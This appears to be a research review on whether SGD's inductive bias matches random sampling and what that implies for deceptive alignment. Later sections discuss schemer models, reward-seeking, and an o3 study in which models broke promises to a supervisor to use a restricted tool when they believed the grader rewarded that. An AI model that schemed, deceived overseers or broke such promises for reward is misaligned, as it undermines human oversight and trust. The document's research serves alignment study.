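Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated Chiang and colleagues' comparison of SGD with guess-and-check in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, and traced the earlier result to SGD's initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, this gave an average test accuracy of 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. When Peleg and Hein switched to the smaller, layer-adjusted initial weights that practitioners use, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3% and guess-and-check's stayed the same.

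In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number rescales the output without changing the predicted class, so the size of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check. It does affect SGD, because large weights produce large outputs, and once every training example is classified correctly, the loss and its gradient are close to zero. Training then nearly stops while some examples are still very near the boundary between the classes. When SGD starts from smaller weights, training continues and widens the margin.

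Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks that guess-and-check had found and that already fit the data perfectly. The further training improved nearly all of them, which is direct evidence that SGD has a bias of its own when data are scarce. Similarly, in the last row of the table above, training beyond the first fit changes the function. Making the networks wider improved the results of SGD but not those of guess-and-check. Making them deeper usually hurt both, which points to an effect of the architecture.

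However, their training sets had at most 32 images. The networks in the Gaussian process comparison were trained on 10,000, and the agreement held even when the team continued training for 64 passes after reaching a perfect fit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used larger training sets in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. Across four small tasks, the typical network with low training loss generally did at least as well as networks trained by SGD. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

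### How the gap changes with more data

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suggested in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the amount of data explains the conflict, and they examined intermediate amounts. They used networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, so they could measure volume by counting weight settings. The smallest network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings.

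To estimate the counts, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It moves randomly through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. If the estimate for a proposed combination is 100 times that of the current one, the algorithm accepts the move only 1% of the time. Each time it visits a combination, it raises that combination's estimate. When the visits are spread evenly over all combinations, the estimates are close to the true proportions. The longest run took 645 hours.

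The table gives test accuracy for the smallest network on all ten classes. The figure for random sampling is the most common accuracy among networks that fit every training example.

| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
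| fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Random sampling catches up with gradient descent as the amount of training data grows, and the range of test accuracies among networks that fit the data narrows. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias has the larger effect when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

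It is much less certain whether the gap would close. Most of the narrowing happened between 30 and 300 examples. The table uses gradient descent on the full training set; with small batches, the gap widened slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. The trend also depends on how the gap is measured. As a ratio of errors, the gap grew on MNIST, where random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

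The effect of network size is also unsettled. Widening the binary networks improved random sampling in five of six comparisons, whereas Peleg and Hein saw no effect of width on guess-and-check. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a much simplified model of a network, guess-and-check improves with depth but worsens with width, eventually becoming inferior to gradient descent. The effect of size probably depends on the architecture and the task, and experiments on a few small networks are unlikely to establish a general law about large ones.

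SGD and random sampling could reach equal test accuracy and still find different kinds of solution. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, to networks found by sampling that favors large volumes. Both kinds had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. After both had memorized some additional noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%.

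### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong form of the volume hypothesis from weaker ones in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025). In the strong form, training draws parameters from the exact Bayesian posterior, so the probability of a parameter setting depends only on the initial distribution and the loss. They think this is probably false for real networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each training step, would sample this way, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD also has the wrong distribution within a single low-loss region wherever the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others.

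The weaker form they favor concerns only which low-loss region training ends in. It holds that training ends in a given region about as often as expected from the share of the initial distribution that the surrounding neighborhood covers. On this account, the optimizer lowers the loss with little bias toward particular regions, and the bias toward simple functions comes from the architecture.

Scherlis and Belrose measure such neighborhoods by starting from a trained network and moving its weights in random directions until its outputs change by more than a small fixed amount. They estimate the volume from the distances moved. In a space with millions of dimensions, this estimate is usually far too low, because a few very long directions contribute most of the volume and random directions miss them. They reduce this error by using information that the Adam optimizer already collects to sample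 flat directions more often, but they don't know how close the resulting estimates are to the true volume.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability of drawing the trained model's neighborhood at random is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), or nearly twelve factors of ten for every parameter. Guess-and-check is hopeless at this size. But this isn't evidence against the volume hypothesis, which concerns the relative probabilities of networks that fit the data. The estimate also covers only one neighborhood, and other parts of the parameter space may produce the same behavior.

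A comparison between networks is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR10, and then a "poisoned" version whose training also rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned network fit the training data but generalized worse, and by the end of training its neighborhood was smaller, as the volume hypothesis predicts. This leaves open whether SGD picks regions in proportion to their volume, because the poisoned network was trained on a different objective and was not just an unlucky run of the same one. They suggest measuring the set of starting points that lead to a given behavior, which would test proportionality directly.

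### SGD as a distorted Bayesian sampler

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes these volumes mathematically. It extends Bayesian statistics to models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, describes how fast the volume of parameters with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. This volume is proportional to ε^λ, so making ε ten times smaller cuts the volume by a factor of 100 if λ is 2, and by a factor of ten billion if λ is 10. With enough data, the Bayesian posterior concentrates where λ is smallest. But as *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out, exact Bayesian inference isn't feasible for real networks, so the theory needs a separate link to SGD.

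*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) was an earlier attempt at such a link. It treated SGD with a constant learning rate as a random process with a stable distribution around a minimum. It assumed the minimum was shaped like a simple bowl, which minima in neural networks generally are not. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) drops this assumption and models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which large flat regions slow the movement.

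Hennick and De Baerdemacker derive that SGD's long-run distribution within a region is a tempered version of the Bayesian one. Tempering raises probabilities to a power and rescales them, so a power of 2 turns odds of 2 to 1 into odds of 4 to 1. Here the power depends on λ and on how easily SGD can move through the region. SGD would then favor many of the same solutions as Bayesian sampling, but to a different degree. They propose that this explains the correlation Mingard and colleagues observed.

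To test this, they trained many copies of a small network on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD reached one cluster more often than approximate Bayesian sampling did, and tempering removed almost all of the difference. But the correction includes a length scale that they chose by comparing the theory's predictions with the observed SGD solutions, so some of the agreement comes from fitting. The derivation also assumes that training settles into a steady state, and it covers a region where λ is roughly constant. It does not address which region training enters, which is probably more important for generalization.

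### What remains untested in large language models

Hennick and De Baerdemacker checked their diffusion model on language models with up to 33 million parameters, but they compared SGD with Bayesian sampling only on the crescents. None of the studies above made that comparison for any language model. Mingard and colleagues used between ten thousand and a million training runs per experiment to count how often training finds each function, and developers of the largest models can afford very few runs.

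The formula for P(f | S) also applies less well to language models than to these classifiers. It assumes that the learner fits every training example, but a model that predicts text always makes errors because the next word is often uncertain. Many language models then go through reinforcement learning, in which their own outputs help determine what they train on next, so there is no fixed training set S to condition on.

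The optimizer may matter too. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that these optimizers partly undo the parameter-function map's preference for simple functions, because their steps are closer to even in function space than in parameter space. In the small classifiers, Adam still found functions about as often as random sampling would, but there the preference for a few functions was overwhelming. It is unknown whether the same would hold in a large model, among behaviors that fit the training data about equally well.

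## Does the bias tell us whether training favors deceptive models?

A language model might behave well in training because it shares its developers' aims, or because it has an unrelated long-term goal and expects the developers to alter or discard it if it misbehaves. Researchers call the second case deceptive alignment, and such a model a schemer. If both kinds of model do everything that training rewards, the data cannot change the odds between them, and only the inductive bias of training can make one more likely than the other. This is why writers on AI alignment became interested in the parameter-function map.

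### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, made the best-known case that training favors schemers in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He began with path dependence, which is how much the final model depends on the route training took, beyond the data and the prior. He cited copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after researchers fine-tuned them on the same data, which suggests high path dependence. He also cited Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD finds a given function about as often as random sampling does, as evidence for low path dependence. He leaned slightly toward low path dependence, but thought deception was the likely result either way.

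Mingard and colleagues' result doesn't show that training has low path dependence, which Hubinger described as similar training runs converging on essentially the same simple solution. Random sampling has no training path, yet its draws differ whenever several functions that fit the data have substantial probability. SGD could therefore agree with random sampling and still reach different solutions in different runs, so the differences among the BERT copies don't by themselves show path dependence. The experiments also compared networks only by their answers on a small test set, and that comparison can't distinguish an honest model from a schemer that behaves well on every test.

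For the low-path-dependence case, Hubinger assumed training so varied and demanding that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want. He compared three classes of model, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's aims, Martin Luther because he wants to understand its instructions and follow them, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to stay out of hell.

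| Class | Why it behaves well | What its goal must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned (Christ) | It has the intended goal | The whole training objective |
| Corrigibly aligned (Luther) | It aims to find out what its developers want and do it | A reliable way to identify what they want |
| Deceptively aligned (Pascal) | Good behavior serves some other long-term goal | Any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins |

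As a first approximation, Hubinger counts the possible models in each class. There is one Christ, several Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal, or schemer, can care about almost anything. He then makes the argument more concrete by dividing a model into a world model, a procedure for pursuing goals, and a goal. All three classes need about the same world model and procedure, so the difference in their complexity comes mainly from the goal. An aligned model's goal becomes harder to specify as the training objective becomes more complicated, but a schemer's goal can stay simple because the schemer can work out what the developers want each time it runs, rather than storing it in its weights.

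That extra reasoning takes computation, so a bias toward fast computation would count against schemers. Hubinger thought this effect was real but weak, because developers keep building larger models that can compute more. He also cited a translation experiment in which the smallest networks able to fit the training data did worst on new text. However, the number of parameters limits both how much a network can compute and how much it can store, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

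His argument for high path dependence does not use simplicity bias. Early in training, a model acquires rough proxies for what its developers want, and correcting them takes many small steps with diminishing returns. Once the model understands the training process, turning a proxy into a long-term goal improves its performance immediately, because the model then has a reason to do whatever training rewards. Evidence about the parameter-function map affects this argument only by making high path dependence less plausible.

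### Counting functions and counting programs

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. There are many more ways to overfit than to generalize, because a network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on new inputs. If counting were a good guide, training would almost always produce a network that overfits. In practice, trained networks usually generalize, as the seven-input ones above did on simple targets. Belrose and Pope concluded that lacking a reason to prefer any possibility doesn't justify treating them all as equally likely.

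Hubinger answered that the right things to count are parameter settings or programs, not functions. He gave the example of a set of points on a straight line. Many functions fit the points, since a memorizer can do anything between them, and only one of these functions is the line. But according to Hubinger, there is more than one way to learn the line, because many programs compute it, including the shortest one with any amount of unused code added.

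For example, suppose each bit of a program comes from a coin toss, so a particular program of L bits has probability 2^−L. Suppose also that the shortest program for the line has 100 bits, and that storing the points takes 1,000. If a memorizer uses another 50 bits to choose its behavior elsewhere, there are 2^50 different memorizers, each with probability 2^−1050. Their total probability is still about 2^−1000, far below the line's 2^−100. The same cancellation made P(K) flat in the Boolean networks.

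With this correction, the comparison with overfitting no longer undermines Hubinger's argument, but counting Pascals supports it much less. There are 2^50 times as many goals that take 50 more bits to specify, but each is 2^50 times less likely, so the number of possible goals adds little. The argument then depends mainly on comparing the simplest goals in each class. Hubinger's talk also makes this comparison and treats it as a good approximation under a simplicity prior.

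Both sides conceded some points. Hubinger agreed that counting functions directly doesn't work, and that some people had probably made the simplistic argument that Belrose and Pope criticized. Belrose and Pope had presented the overfitting argument only as an example of absurd reasoning, and they did not dispute that a line can be implemented in many ways. They still saw no reason to expect conclusions about random programs to apply to neural networks. Hubinger said that he had used the theory of random programs to expose an error, and that his expectation of deception did not depend on that theory.

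One commenter pointed out that "only one Christ" makes no sense as a count of parameter settings, because many settings compute any given function. Hubinger replied that he had simplified for a talk. The same commenter objected that nobody knows enough about parameter settings to count them, and Hubinger answered that he reasons with substitutes he can analyze, such as a preference for small circuits or fast programs. The dispute had therefore moved from functions to parameters, and neither side had measured the relevant quantity, which is the share of parameter space that each class of model occupies. Musat's partly negative result for random looped transformers, described above, is a reason not to assume that random programs are a good guide.

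Belrose and Pope also rejected the division of a model into parts. They doubted that a network has a separate goal that could be set to "gold coins" while everything else stayed the same. If they are right, we can infer little about the complexity of the whole network from the complexity of its goal alone.

### How much a simpler goal could save

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already examined the simplicity argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He distinguished between the length of a network's algorithm when written in an ordinary programming language and the number of parameters the network needs to encode it. The second kind of simplicity relates more directly to the parameter-function map, because an algorithm that uses few parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more parameter settings implement it.

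Carlsmith doubted that schemers would gain much on this measure. An advanced model needs a concept of what its developers want to do well in training, whatever its own goal is. Once that concept is part of the world model, an aligned goal only has to point to it. A schemer's goal must also point to something, so any gain comes only from the difference between the two pointers.

A pointer to one item among a billion takes about 30 bits, which would fit into two of a large model's billions of parameters at 16 bits each. If probability falls as 2^−K, saving 30 bits makes a schemer about a billion times as likely. Whether such a small saving matters depends on how steeply the prior falls with this kind of complexity, which nobody has measured for goals. Hubinger likewise said that the size of the gap matters a great deal and is unknown. He thought researchers might overcome a disadvantage of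 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, with modest changes to training, whereas 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different training process.

Carlsmith did not endorse a strict count of possible models either, because it ignores which models training favors. He gave some weight to a looser argument that, because many different goals would lead a model to scheme, scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a reason to think training avoids it. Belrose and Pope objected that this still assumes something close to a uniform prior. Carlsmith put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed models trained with ordinary methods, based partly on other considerations.

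### From simple labelings to simple goals

Two models that behave identically on every possible input are the same function, so the parameter-function map cannot distinguish them, even if one is a schemer that never finds an opportunity to act. P(f) can differ between an honest model and a schemer only if they would behave differently on some input, such as one showing that the developers have lost control.

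Kolmogorov complexity cannot favor the schemer's behavior by much. If we add an instruction to the shortest program for a schemer, telling it to treat every situation as part of training, the new program does what it expects training to reward on all inputs and is longer only by that instruction. So for any schemer there is a function of nearly the same complexity that never defects, though most people would not call the reasoning behind it honest. The complexity of a behavior is a different quantity from the complexity of a motive, and the parameter-function map concerns only behavior.

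The experiments by Valle Pérez, Mingard and their colleagues also measured the complexity of things far removed from goals, namely 128-bit truth tables and labels for small sets of images. No one has run a comparable experiment, assigning a complexity to "collect gold coins forever" and then checking how much parameter space goes to networks that pursue it. A function with a short English description can still take up little of the parameter space, as copying the first bit does in Kövér and colleagues' theorem.

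Simplicity also doesn't make a function desirable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, warn that training may favor a simple solution over the one its developers intended. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and often ran past the coin when the researchers moved it. "Go right" fit the training data perfectly and was probably easier to learn than "get the coin". Belrose and Pope's observation that networks generalize well does not rule out such failures, because learning the wrong simple rule is a different error from overfitting. But the agent wasn't deceiving anyone, so the experiment is not evidence for schemers either.

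### What reinforcement learning selects

The prior P(f) describes networks with random weights, but developers apply reinforcement learning to models already trained on text. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from the range of behaviors the pretrained model shows. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines how strongly training selects a pattern of thought, through the behavior it causes, with how likely that pattern was beforehand.

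*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this combination into a formula. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task, and an attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the average of the group. If a share π of attempts shows a behavior, and their mean advantage is Ā, then each batch of training changes the behavior's log-weight by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

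where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behavior that appears in 1% of attempts therefore gains weight a tenth as fast as an equally advantageous one that appears in 10%. The Beam team found that the model's behavior before reinforcement learning did predict alignment-relevant behavior afterward, but that the frequencies could change dramatically. Predictions improved when the team included the advantage as well as the initial frequency.

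Selection can also spread traits that earn no reward themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which reward depended only on an action's quality, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If none of the available actions showed the trait, it could not spread. A low initial probability therefore protects against a trait most reliably when it is so low that the trait never appears during training.

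In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a more general quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They tested it on several training pipelines and models, aiming to measure which traits training favors rather than rely on qualitative arguments. *Physics of RL* uses a simpler toy model to study when reasoning about reward should prevail over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. Its hypothesis is that more diverse training favors reasoning about reward because this reasoning can help in every environment, while a specialized habit helps only in some. In the toy model, enough diversity lets this reasoning dominate even if its starting probability is very low.

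*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from a frontier model. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If a model seeks the grader's reward, the two copies should behave differently.

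In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 |
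| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In 14 coding tests that used harmless style preferences, such as which kind of loop to write, the model also became more likely to side with the grader during the run. Its tendency to side with other authorities changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more obedient. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The average difference was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one.

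This is good evidence about one training run, but it may not generalize. In a December 2026 course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two results don't contradict each other, because o3 and Olmo 3 are different models and were trained differently. But together they make it unlikely that reinforcement learning always has this effect, regardless of scale.

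Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek approval to avoid modification and pursue another goal later. Only the second kind is deceptively aligned, or a schemer. The first kind could still be dangerous, for instance by trying to take control of the grading, but it has no hidden long-term goal to protect.

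Hubinger argued from simplicity that a model was unlikely to care about reward itself, because reward is usually complicated to specify in terms of the model's environment. The late version of o3 clearly took its beliefs about reward into account, but the test doesn't show whether it valued reward itself or used it as a means to something else, so his prediction remains untested.
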